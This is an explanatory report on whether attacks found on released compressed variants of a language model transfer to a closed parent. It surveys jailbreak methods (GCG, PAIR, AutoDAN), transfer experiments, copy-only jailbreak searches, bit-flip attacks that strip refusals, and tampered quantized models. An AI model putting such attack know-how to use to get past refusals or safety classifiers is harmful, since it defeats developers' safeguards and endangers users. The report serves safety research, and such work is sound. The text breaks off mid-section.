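# Does Releasing Compressed Versions of an AI Model Weaken the Safety of the Larger Model Kept Closed?

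## What are compressed variants, and how could one endanger a model kept closed?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes its output by combining the user's input with its weights, which are numbers, usually many billions of them, set during training. A developer can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model (an open-weight model), or keep them on its own servers and sell access by the query. Many developers publish a small model and keep a larger one closed.

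Developers often make a small model from a large one, usually by distillation, quantization or pruning. The large model is called the parent and the small one a compressed variant. Anyone who downloads the variant can study a model related to the parent on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor them or ban their account. The worry is that something an attacker learns from the variant will also work on the parent.

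People easily confuse this worry with the worry that the small model will do harm by itself. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the two open-weight models (train them further on data of the attackers' choosing) to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. That harm would be just as large if no parent model existed.

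### From weights to words

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in that vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(x) = exp(z_x / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here z_x is the logit of token x, and the temperature τ controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates refusals the same way. After a request for something dangerous, a model with good refusal training puts most of the probability on words that begin an apology. A jailbreak is an input that shifts the probability to other words, so that the model answers a request its developer trained it to refuse.

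### Three ways to shrink a model

Distillation works directly on these probabilities. Ordinary training shows a model only the one token that actually came next in some document. In distillation a large teacher model supplies its whole distribution over possible next tokens, near misses included, and a smaller student model learns to reproduce it. Google DeepMind's Gemma Team trained two small open-weight models this way, and *Gemma 2* (2024), the team's report, gives the quantity that training minimizes:

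loss = − Σ_x P_T(x | context) × log P_S(x | context)

P_T is the teacher's probability for token x and P_S is the student's. If the teacher gives the three tokens in a toy vocabulary probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.887 (with natural logarithms). A student that matched the teacher exactly would score about 0.802, the lowest value possible with this teacher, and each training step adjusts the student's weights to reduce that gap. The richer signal produced a better model in one comparison, where the team trained two models of 2 billion parameters (essentially, weights) on 500 billion tokens each. The model trained with a teacher averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, against 60.3 for the one trained without.

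In a looser form, the student trains on text that the teacher generated. The Gemma Team used this form in the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In either form, the student ends up with its own weights, none of which need resemble any particular weight in the teacher.

Quantization keeps the model's structure but stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.08 and 0.08. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the range gets 16 evenly spaced levels, with 15 gaps of 0.16 / 15, or about 0.0107, between them. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest level. A weight of 0.03 becomes about 0.0267, an error of 0.0033. The largest possible error is half a gap, about 0.0053, which occurs when a weight is halfway between two levels.

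Practical formats divide the weights into small blocks with a separate scale for each, so that one unusually large weight does not stretch the grid for all the others. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by the same Google team, reports that compression shrinks the family's 31-billion-parameter model from 64 gigabytes to 19.2. The team also trained its models with the rounding in mind, a technique called quantization-aware training. This extra training shifts the weights to suit the grid before the final rounding, so the simple error bound no longer applies to the distance between the compressed weights and the weights from before it.

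Pruning removes parts of the model. In its simplest version, which Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, set out before turning to a more flexible one, a mask M of zeros and ones multiplies the weights W entry by entry:

W′ = W ⊙ M, where M = 0 if |W| < α, and M = 1 otherwise

With a threshold α of 0.01, a weight of 0.004 becomes zero and a weight of −0.03 stays as it is.

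For language models, developers tend to remove whole components, which saves more computing than setting scattered weights to zero. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA did this. Its researchers ran 1,024 sample texts through a model with 15 billion parameters, scored each neuron, attention head and internal channel by how strongly it responded, and removed the lowest scorers. This seriously damages the model, so they retrained what was left to match the uncut model's outputs. Retraining the resulting 8-billion-parameter model took 94 billion tokens, compared with 8 trillion for training the original.

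The NVIDIA team measured how far the pruned model's outputs were from its parent's using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Right after the best of the cuts, the divergence was 6.33. Retraining on about 1.8 billion tokens reduced it to 0.37, while a model of the same size that started from random weights reached only 2.34 after the same amount of training. This suggests that the inherited weights helped the pruned model behave much more like its parent, at least early in retraining.

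### How close is a released model to its parent?

Released models can be roughly ranked by how much of the parent is still in the file, which is what matters to an attacker. Copies of the parent's own weights are closest to the parent, followed by distilled students and then sibling models, which share a developer and perhaps data, a tokenizer or training methods with the closed model but are not known to derive from it. This ranking is a guess about danger, and experiments are needed to test whether attacks carry over better between closer relatives.

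A plain quantized copy is the compressed variant closest to its parent. In the rounding example, anyone with the 4-bit file knows each of the parent's weights to within 0.0053. A developer that published such a copy of its flagship but kept the 16-bit original closed would be keeping very little secret, which may be why clear cases are hard to find. Google published the quantized Gemma 4 models together with the unrounded ones, so there is no closed original to endanger. OpenAI ran the later training of its gpt-oss models with most of the weights already stored at 4.25 bits each, and released them in that form.

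Pruning offers a better documented pair. NVIDIA wrote on the model card for Minitron-8B-Base that it obtained the model "by pruning Nemotron-4 15B", and that it had reduced the embedding size, the number of attention heads and the inner width of the feed-forward layers. The parent was probably closed, but the evidence is thin. In *Where is the model from?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user ethanc8 asked about the origin of the 15B model because NVIDIA's own page did not seem to list it, and a second user had come looking for the same reason. This suggests that NVIDIA had not officially released the parent, though a copy may have been circulating anyway.

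Llama 4 is the clearest case of distillation. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, whose weights Meta held back because the model was still in training. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters and Maverick had 400 billion. Meta stated that it "codistilled" Maverick from Behemoth, meaning that it computed most of the teacher's targets while the teacher was still in training. The loss combined soft targets (the teacher's probabilities) with hard targets (the actual next token) in proportions that changed during training. The announcement is less clear about Scout, since its opening summary describes both models as distilled from Behemoth but its technical passage names only Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an overview from January, still described Behemoth only as a teacher that Meta had previewed.

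OpenAI's gpt-oss models are siblings of its closed models. They share a lot with those models but are not known to descend from them. Their tokenizer extends the one OpenAI used for the closed models GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI screened their training data for hazardous weapons knowledge with filters it had built for GPT-4o. It taught them to reason with reinforcement learning techniques "similar" to those behind o3, another closed model, and said this gave them a personality like that of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI does not name a parent or teacher model in its account of the training.

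Other developers have not disclosed which model served as the teacher. Google, for example, has not said whether its closed Gemini models helped train Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, which have open weights. *Gemma 2* describes the teacher only as "a large language model". It also mentions "target distillation from 27B to 9B", which suggests that the teacher was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Google published that model, so if this is right, the two smaller models had an open teacher for their basic training. But the report also states that a "larger model" wrote most of the example answers used in the assistant stage, apparently for the 27B too. If so, that model cannot be one of the released Gemma 2 models, because the 27B is the largest of them. A Gemini model would be the natural candidate, though Google did not confirm this. There is less evidence about Gemma 4. It uses the same tokenizer as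 Gemini, but the passages on its training name no teacher.

The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba are a more recent case that raises the same question. In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and, unlike earlier Qwen flagships, no open weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Small and medium Qwen4 models will follow as open releases, according to *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. Neither article indicates whether the smaller models are derived from Max. If they are, anyone will be able to download models derived from a closed flagship, which is the situation this report examines.

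Models for phones and other devices belong on the list because they have to be compressed to fit. The developer puts the weights on hardware that the customer owns, so a skilled owner may be able to extract them even if they were never published. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Mini-4B-Instruct* (2024) lists one such model as pruned and distilled from the same Nemotron-4 15B. Google has disclosed less. In the launch post for its newest open family, *Gemma 4*, Google invites Android developers to build on the two smallest models now for "forward-compatibility with Gemini Nano 4", its own model for phones. This suggests that the models are closely related, but the post doesn't say how.

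Developers normally train a model in two stages, first on raw text and then as an assistant, and refusals come mostly from the second. In any of these pairs, the variant may share much of the larger model's first-stage training but little of its second. Minitron-8B-Base is a pruned copy of a raw text predictor, and NVIDIA warns that it may return toxic responses, especially to toxic prompts. Nobody needs a jailbreak for it, and looking for one would teach an attacker little about how any parent refuses. With Llama 4, Meta places the codistillation in the first stage and describes separate recipes for turning Maverick and Behemoth into assistants. The Gemma 2 models, however, learned how to answer largely from a teacher's answers, and they may well have learned its way of refusing too. What a variant inherits in the second stage probably matters more for jailbreaks, but developers say less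 about it.

### Who can reach the parent, and what protects it

Some closed parents are available for anyone to query. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that Alibaba made Qwen4-Max generally available through its cloud service. Outsiders therefore have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the weights. Downloading a model gives an attacker white-box access, which lets them see every weight and compute gradients that show how a small change to an input would change the output.

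Other parent models are used only inside the company. When Meta released Maverick, outsiders had no way to prompt Behemoth, so even a jailbreak that worked perfectly on both models would have been useless to them. Hostile text can still reach an internal model if the company lets it read web pages, email or code from outside. Internal models also sometimes become products, and an attacker who had prepared on the variant would then be ready on the first day. This is a reason to consider the order of releases as well as what is public at any one time.

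A hosted model is protected by refusal training and by external safeguards, and compression affects only the refusal training. That training is in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights gets it too, and a compressed variant may keep some version of it. The external safeguards include classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring of how customers use the model, and account suspensions. OpenAI made this distinction when it told developers who adopt gpt-oss that they may need extra safeguards to replicate the system-level protections in its hosted products. Meta likewise listed its training-time measures separately from tools such as Llama Guard, a model that checks inputs and outputs against a policy.

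An input that gets past the variant's refusals may still fail against the parent's. Even if it gets past both, a classifier on the hosted service may block the input or the parent's response. Having the variant doesn't help an attacker practice against that classifier, but anyone can practice against it if the service uses a public one, such as Meta's Llama Guard.

### Routes from the variant to the parent

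The most direct route is the transfer attack. An attacker uses the variant as a surrogate (a stand-in open to inspection), searches it for an input that breaks its refusals, and sends the same input to the parent. Zhao and colleagues described this arrangement for image classifiers, where customers have the compressed models and the full model is hidden. The attack works only if the attacker can reach the parent, the parent's refusals fail on the same input, and the input gets past the external safeguards. It appeals to attackers because nearly all of the searching happens offline, where the developer cannot see it, and only the finished input reaches the parent.

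A compressed variant can also reveal information about its parent, even when the parent is used only internally. Anyone who downloads Gemma 4 gets Gemini's tokenizer, and a pruned model's dimensions are a lower bound on its parent's. In the extreme case, a variant reveals the parent's weights, and how much of them it reveals depends almost entirely on how closely the two models are related. A plain 4-bit copy reveals the parent's weights up to rounding error. A pruned copy contains some of the parent's components, but retraining has changed them by an unknown amount, and the components that were cut are missing. A distilled student shares no weights with its teacher and can reveal only the teacher's behavior, much of which a paying customer could observe by querying the teacher.

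Fine-tuning a compressed variant does not change the parent, whose weights stay on a server the attacker cannot write to. It looks like the most alarming route because it so readily strips refusals from an open-weight model, but the damage stays with the small model unless the attacker uses that model against the parent. An attacker might train the variant to write jailbreaks, or train it on the parent's answers to make it a better surrogate. If the developer sells fine-tuning of the parent, the attacker could also use the variant to test harmful training data cheaply.

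### The marginal effect of a release

Suppose that a transfer attack from a published variant succeeds on 40% of attempts against the closed parent. That number is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result as scored by some stated judge. Taken alone it does not settle whether the release made the parent less safe, because attackers had other options before the release and still have them. The quantity of interest is the marginal effect:

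marginal effect = attacker's success with the release − attacker's success with the best alternative

The alternatives include using an unrelated open-weight model as the surrogate, reusing jailbreaks already in circulation, and trial and error against the parent itself. Trial and error costs little at $1.50 per million input tokens, the price Stan gives for Qwen4-Max. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attacks developed on an unrelated open model succeed 35% of the time and trial and error succeeds 38% of the time. The release has then added 2 percentage points, not 40. If trial and error already succeeds 90% of the time, the release has added nothing, because a sensible attacker would ignore the variant.

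The comparison is fair only if both attackers get the same budget. An attacker who needs 10,000 suspicious queries to break the parent will probably lose the account first, while one who searched offline and sends only five may not. With unlimited queries, the two might succeed equally often and the release would seem harmless, but a cap of five could reveal a large difference. The amounts of money, time and skill allowed can also hide or exaggerate the effect.

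Each route also needs its own baseline. For a leak, the baseline is what an outsider could have learned by querying the parent or reading its documentation. If the parent is used only internally, that may be close to nothing, so even a modest disclosure counts in full as added risk. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the harm a small model does by itself when it compared gpt-oss with open models already in circulation. A release could also make the parent safer, because outside researchers can study the variant too. If they find a weakness that the parent shares and the developer repairs it, attackers may end up worse off than if the developer had released nothing.

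## Do attacks found on a quantized or pruned copy work on the full model?

Attacks found on a compressed copy of an image classifier usually work on the full model if the compression was mild. Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for language models. The closest studies either test jailbreaks found on the full model against the compressed copy, or look for inputs that work only on the copy.

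### A hidden classifier and its compressed copies

Zhao and colleagues introduced the scenario of a hidden full model and public compressed copies at the MLSys conference in 2019. They had ordinary products in mind, such as antivirus software that includes a compressed malware detector. A malware author could reverse-engineer that detector to learn how to evade the full one.

The experiments used two small image classifiers. One had 431,000 parameters and identified handwritten digits with 99.36% accuracy. The other had 1.3 million parameters and sorted small photographs into ten categories with 85.93% accuracy. An attack on such a classifier adds a faint pattern to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. The attacker usually finds the pattern by following the gradient, changing the pixels in small steps that increase the classifier's error.

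Zhao and colleagues tested three scenarios. In the first, they made the altered pictures on a compressed network and used them against that same network. In the second, they made the pictures on the full network and used them against compressed ones, as an attacker might if a company had shrunk a public model for its own product. In the third, they made the pictures on compressed networks and used them against the full one, as an attacker might after downloading a compressed variant in order to attack the original.

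Attacks found on moderately pruned networks transferred well to the full network, even though the team had retrained the pruned networks for at least 300 passes through the data. Attacks found on extremely sparse networks did not transfer. (The paper's conclusion states the opposite about heavily pruned networks, but this contradicts the paper's own results.) This lack of transfer may not protect anyone in practice, because networks that sparse had also lost much of their accuracy and a company would have little reason to release them.

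Quantization made little difference above 8 bits. At 4 bits, transfer became somewhat harder in both directions, which the team attributed mainly to clipping. Their 4-bit format could not store large values, so it reduced them all to the same maximum. An efficient attack alters the pixels that feed the largest weights. If many weights in the copy are tied for largest, the attack may rely on some that are not especially large in the original. Formats that give each small block of weights its own scale should clip less, so clipping may hinder transfer less in today's language models.

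The team also measured roughly how often attacks transfer without a compressed copy, which is the baseline for judging how much a copy helps. They trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights and checked how many altered pictures fooled both. Only 7% carried over between the digit networks, but 60% did between the photograph networks. A compressed copy could therefore have added up to 93 percentage points for digits, but at most 40 for photographs. It is hard to tell how much it did add, because the paper plots the networks' accuracy under attack and gives no matching transfer percentage for the copies. The baseline is also high for an attacker without a copy, who would need the company's training data and network design to reproduce it. It comes from a single attack method, one of three that the team chose because they expected them to transfer badly.

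### Why pruning preserves weaknesses

Later work on pruning mostly agrees with the 2019 result, and adds that the timing of the pruning matters. In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) studied universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many pictures. When they pruned a finished network, perturbations built on the pruned copy harmed the full network as much as those built on the full network itself. When they pruned during training, perturbations from the resulting network did about half as much harm.

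A network pruned during training can learn different features. On photographs, this pruning also lowered accuracy from 94.02% to 79.51%, while pruning after training lowered it by at most 2.4 points. So the copies that behaved most like the original in ordinary use were also the most useful for attacking it.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, offer a theory that would help to explain this. A network is easy to prune when a few of its neurons have much larger weights than the rest, since removing the others changes little. But those few neurons also amplify small changes to the input. If an attacker can shift every input to a neuron by up to δ, the largest change in the neuron's raw output is

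largest change = δ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where w₁ to wₙ are the neuron's weights. Suppose that a layer has three neurons whose absolute weights sum to 4, 0.5 and 0.2. With δ = 0.1, the attacker can move the first neuron's output by 0.4 but the others' by only 0.05 and 0.02. Pruning removes the two weak neurons and keeps the sensitive one. The same small change to the input then moves that neuron by 0.4 in the copy and in the original alike. Barsbey and colleagues found that compressed models do inherit the original's vulnerability, and that networks with this lopsided structure are more open to universal perturbations.

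Attacks transfer just as strongly in the opposite direction, from a full model to its compressed copies. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) built attacks on full image networks and tested them on copies with 10% to 50% of their filters (the networks' pattern detectors) removed. One standard attack cut the accuracy of the full ResNet50 network to 7.8% and that of its pruned copies to between 7.1% and 8.3%.

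NVIDIA made Minitron by pruning a trained model, as these researchers did with their networks, which is a reason for concern about similar releases. But NVIDIA also retrained the pruned model heavily, and no experiment on image classifiers shows how much of a language model's weaknesses would remain after that retraining.

### How rounding can mislead an attacker

Studies of quantized image models disagree. Matachana and colleagues found that perturbations built on quantized networks had only limited success against the full network. Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022) reported in *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* that attacks transferred better from quantized models to the originals than from the originals to quantized models. The two teams used different networks, but the difference in how they searched for attacks probably matters more.

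Rounding can make a gradient useless for finding attacks. Suppose a network rounds one of its internal values to the nearest whole number. A tiny change to the input that moves this value from 2.2 to 2.3 has no effect on the output, because both round to 2, so the gradient is zero. A bigger change that moves the value to 2.6 makes it round to 3 and may change the answer. The weakness still exists, but the gradient no longer helps an attacker find it, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

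Matachana and colleagues rounded internal values as well as weights, to between 2 and 4 bits, and searched with gradients. On photographs, the perturbations they built on quantized networks fooled those same networks 54% to 63% of the time. Perturbations imported from the full and pruned networks fooled them at least 67% of the time. An attack designed for a network ought to beat an imported one, so the quantized networks were probably not sturdier. The rounding had spoiled the search. The weak transfer to the full network may then reflect a poor attack more than any real difference between the two networks. (On a second set of pictures, of house numbers, quantization made little difference either way.)

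Parekh and colleagues worked with 8-bit models, and their software could not compute gradients for quantized models. They used three attacks that need no gradients: rotating and shifting the picture, adding black and white dots, and blending in random noise. Gradient masking cannot weaken such attacks. That may explain why transfer to the original was not poor, but not why it was better than transfer in the other direction. The team explains the difference by arguing that quantized models are more robust and so force the attacker to find stronger attacks. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the quantized models were easier to attack than the original. Anyone can add random noise to a picture without owning a copy of the model, so the result is little evidence of how much a release would help an attacker.

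Even when gradients are available, the copy's may point in a different direction from the parent's. If an attacker takes a small step of size ε along the copy's gradient, the parent's error grows by approximately

increase in error ≈ ε × (length of the parent's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 gives the attacker the full effect and a cosine of 0 gives none. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019), the cosines between full and quantized photograph classifiers were close to 0, and attacks transferred poorly in both directions. *David and Goliath* (2024), a study of networks for small devices, traces the mismatch to rounding that turns different weights and internal values into the same integer.

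How closely the gradients of the quantized and full models match depends on the attack. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) compares attacks that cover one patch of a picture with attacks that alter all the pixels slightly. For patches, the cosine between the 32-bit and 8-bit gradients was 0.2842, so a small step along the 8-bit gradient would have about 28% of the effect on the 32-bit model that an equal step along its own gradient would have. At 2 bits, the cosine was 0.1026 for patches and 0.0791 for the pixel attack.

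Attackers can also make their attacks transfer better between models with different bit widths by building the surrogate model with quantization in mind, according to *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023). So a developer who sees an ordinary attack fail to transfer can't assume that an adapted one would fail too.

Much of this research tests whether compression makes a network easier or harder to fool, not whether attacks found on the compressed copy work on the full model. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed that research in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* and found contradictory results. They noted that the two main studies in which pruning seemed to help had not reported results for projected gradient descent, a standard strong attack. A compressed copy can also seem harder to attack than it is because of gradient masking, which hides the gradients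 an attack relies on without removing the underlying weakness. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) found that quantized networks resisted gradient-based attacks better than pruned ones did, and attributed this to masking.

Masking is probably less of an obstacle in language models. The most common quantization methods round only the weights, and do so once, before the model runs. The model's internal values can still change smoothly with the input, so its gradients remain informative, though they may differ from the full model's because the weights differ.

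### What quantization does to refusals

A language model's refusals are also less stable than a classifier's labels, because a slight shift in the probabilities of the first few words can turn a refusal into an answer. Two studies compared refusals in the same models at different precisions, without any attack. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on another benchmark, SORRY-Bench. The table gives the percentage of requests each model fulfilled.

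| Model | Study | 16-bit | 8-bit integer | 4-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Zahran and colleagues | 13.2 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Zahran and colleagues | 4.4 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | Zahran and colleagues | 5.7 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agnihotri and colleagues | 14.7 | 13.3 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Agnihotri and colleagues | 56.7 | 59.8 | 77.6 |

All five models complied more often at 4 bits than at 16. For four of them, the increase was between 2 and 4.5 percentage points, small enough that chance could account for some of it. Compliance rose by 21 points in the fifth, Qwen3-1.7B, but 42% of its 4-bit answers were incoherent repetition, compared with 3% at 16 bits, and the judge may have counted some of that text as compliance.

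The effect also depends on the quantization method and the kind of request. A 16-bit Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of SORRY-Bench requests, while a copy made with AWQ, a method that limits rounding error in the most influential weights, fulfilled 11%. On a benchmark of often morally gray requests to deceive people, the 4-bit copy complied 53.7% of the time and the original 42.7%. The same copy followed harmless instructions almost as well as the original, so it had not simply broken down.

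None of these experiments pruned a language model, but they show that some requests succeed on a 4-bit copy only because of the rounding and will fail on the full model.

### Flaws that only the copy has

Attacks can also be designed to fool a compressed copy but not the original. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) compared a full ResNet50 with a quantized copy. Their accuracies were similar, at 72.1% and 70.1%, but on 8.1% of the pictures one was right and the other wrong. An ordinary attack built on the quantized copy usually fooled the original too. The team then designed an attack to cause errors in the copy while avoiding them in the original. Across three network designs, it fooled only the copy on 92.3% to 97% of pictures when the copy was quantized, and on 98% to 100% when it was pruned.

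The same paper also tested an attacker who has only the quantized copy. This attacker trains a stand-in for the original by imitating the copy, then uses it to predict which inputs the original would classify correctly. The attack still fooled the copy but not the original 71.1% to 96.2% of the time, so the copy revealed a good deal about how the original would respond. An attacker who wanted to fool both models could presumably use the same kind of stand-in to find inputs that do so.

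Agnihotri and colleagues applied the idea to jailbreaks. With full access to the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3-4B, they ran an automated search for one short piece of text that would make the 4-bit copy comply with harmful requests while the 16-bit model refused them. They then added this text to 426 requests not used in the search. They scored the answers in two ways, with a language model trained to decide whether an answer really fulfills the request and with a program that checks for stock refusal phrases.

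| Judge | Added text | 16-bit model complied | 4-bit copy complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 35.92% | 44.13% |
| Language model | Yes | 32.63% | 46.24% |
| Phrase check | No | 38.26% | 46.24% |
| Phrase check | Yes | 44.60% | 80.05% |

As judged by the language model, the text made the copy slightly more compliant and the original slightly less, widening the gap between them from about 8 points to about 14. An attacker using this text on the original would have done a little worse than one who added nothing. A compressed copy can therefore have a weakness that the original lacks, even if nobody tampered with the weights beforehand.

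A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose only two openings are possible, a refusal and an agreement, and the refusal's logit is higher by 0.2. The softmax formula then gives the refusal a probability of 55%. If rounding errors together shift the difference by 0.3 in favor of agreement, the probability of refusal falls to 47.5%, and agreement becomes more likely. If the refusal's logit is higher by 5, the same shift only lowers its probability from 99.3% to 99.1%. Flaws of this kind should therefore be most common where the original model was already close to agreeing.

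The effect Agnihotri and colleagues found is small. The added text raised the number of successful requests by 9 out of 426 on the copy and lowered it by 14 on the original. The team did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds or report confidence intervals. The 8-point gap that existed before the attack is less likely to be due to chance.

The phrase check gives a much higher compliance rate, 80%, because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, even if the answer says nothing useful. The search rewarded the copy for beginning its answer agreeably, and in a sample of 64 requests, the number of the copy's answers that opened with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37. The language model also judges whether the answer delivers what the user asked for, and often it did not. Many of the new answers followed the formatting instructions in the added text but had little harmful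 content.

The choice of judge affects results even without an attack. The 16-bit Qwen3-4B fulfilled 35.9% of SORRY-Bench requests according to the judge used here, but 14.7% according to a different language model in the earlier benchmark. The two tests also differed in other ways, but attack success rates from different studies still should not be compared as though they were on the same scale.

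The experiment shows that some flaws exist only in the compressed copy, but not how common they are, because the search penalized any text that also worked on the 16-bit model. Flaws that an attacker plants to appear only after compression don't show how common copy-only flaws are either. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), a tampered add-on raised attack success from 7% at full precision to between 48% and 94% in 4-bit copies. *All-in-One* (2026) reports that earlier attacks of this sort did not carry over from one kind of compression to another.

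Zahran and colleagues removed the refusals of 16-bit models by altering a small number of bits in the stored weights, which an attacker might do by exploiting faults in computer memory. They then quantized the altered models. Conversion to 8 bits changed the attack's success rate by less than 5%, but conversion to 4 bits, which preserves much less of the detail in the weights, cut it by 35% on average. To use this attack on a closed parent, an attacker would already need to be able to alter its weights. Still, the results fit the image results, in which copies at 8 bits or more behaved much like the original and copies at 4 bits began to diverge.

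### Jailbreaks that travel from the full model to the copy

*HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) comes closest to measuring jailbreak transfer directly. They developed jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B, an open language model, and tried them on two quantized copies, one made with AWQ and the other with a similar method, GPTQ. The percentages below are attack success rates as judged by people.

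| Method | Original | AWQ copy | GPTQ copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 33.9 | 44.6 | 39.3 |
| Role play | 69.6 | 69.6 | 62.5 |
| PAIR (another language model rewrites the request) | 94.6 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| AutoDAN (automated search over whole prompts) | 100 | 71.4 | 67.9 |
| GCG (gradient-guided search for added text) | 92.9 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

Role play worked about as well on the copies as on the original. The automated methods were much less effective on the copies, and GCG declined the most. On the AWQ copy, it succeeded no more often than the plain question. GCG needs white-box access, so of the methods in the table, it would benefit most from a downloaded copy. An attacker can write a role-play prompt without one. If GCG transfers as poorly from a copy to the full model, the copy would be least useful for the attacks it makes possible.

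The study is too small to settle this. It used only 56 questions, so each one accounts for 1.8 percentage points. Belkhiter and colleagues also classed half of their severity levels as legal and ethical. One question asks how to take a good photograph, which a model would be expected to answer anyway, so an answer hardly counts as a successful attack. The judges also disagreed about the GCG attack on the AWQ copy. An automated judge rated 62.5% of cases as full compliance, while people counted only 42.9% as successes.

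Most importantly, the jailbreaks transferred from the full model to the copies. No published study seems to have measured how often a jailbreak found on a quantized or pruned language model works on the full-precision original. Agnihotri and colleagues had both versions of the same model, but they searched only for inputs on which the two would behave differently.

The existing evidence supports the guess that a jailbreak that barely works on the copy should often fail on the parent, while one that works by a wide margin should usually succeed, because rounding shifts the model's probabilities by a similar amount whichever version the attacker starts from. An attacker can search for jailbreaks with wide margins, since trying more candidates on a private copy takes only computing time. Each jailbreak also doesn't need to be reliable. Suppose that 40% of the jailbreaks found on a copy also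 worked on the parent, and that they succeeded or failed independently. An attacker who sent five of them would have a 92% chance of getting at least one past the parent's refusals, though external safeguards could still stop it. In practice, jailbreaks from the same search are likely to fail together, which would lower that figure.

The missing experiment would take little compute. Both versions of Qwen3-4B are easy to obtain, and the search by Agnihotri and colleagues took three hours on one machine. A team could search for jailbreaks on the 4-bit copy, without penalizing those that also work on the 16-bit original, and then submit a fixed number of them to the original. As a baseline, it would need to repeat the search on an unrelated open model of similar size. The same test with a pruned copy would cover pruning.

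## Do attacks found on a distilled student work on its teacher?

Attacks found on a model are more likely to work on a teacher if the model has been distilled from the teacher's answers. The evidence comes from three pairs of open-weight models, with students that the researchers trained themselves. No one has yet run the equivalent test on a student that a developer published and a teacher that it kept closed.

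A distilled student is harder to reason about than a quantized copy because it usually resembles its teacher only in what it learned from the teacher's outputs.

### The conjecture about Vicuna

Researchers have suspected since at least 2023 that attacks found on a student might work on its teacher. That year, Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG, the gradient-guided search for text to add to a prompt, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran the search on open models, including Vicuna, and the text it found also worked on commercial models, especially GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues conjectured that this explained the strong transfer.

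Testing the conjecture would have required a second Vicuna, trained without ChatGPT data but otherwise identical. Without that comparison, it remained possible that GPT-3.5 was just easier to attack than the other commercial models. The conjecture is now mostly of historical interest, because later researchers ran a version of this test on open models.

### Measuring jailbreaks and models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, began with 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They rewrote each of 313 harmful requests using 33 jailbreak strategies, which gave 10,329 adversarial inputs. Each model answered each input ten times, for about 2 million responses in all.

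A language model acting as judge gave every response a score between 0 (safe or irrelevant) and 1 (harmful and fully helpful). The team then calculated two numbers for each input on each model:

jailbreak strength = average of the ten scores

jailbreak success = highest of the ten scores

Suppose a model refuses nine times and gives an answer scored 0.9 the tenth time. The jailbreak's strength is the average score, 0.09, and its success is the highest score, 0.9. The team measured strength on the source model, which an attacker owns and can sample freely, and success on the target, where one bad answer may be all the attacker needs. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so sampling only one response could have given either extreme.

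The third measure, representation similarity, compares how two models organize ordinary text. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the representation of the last token about four-fifths of the way through the network. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations and drew a link to each of them. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their links:

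similarity = links present in both models / links present in at least one model

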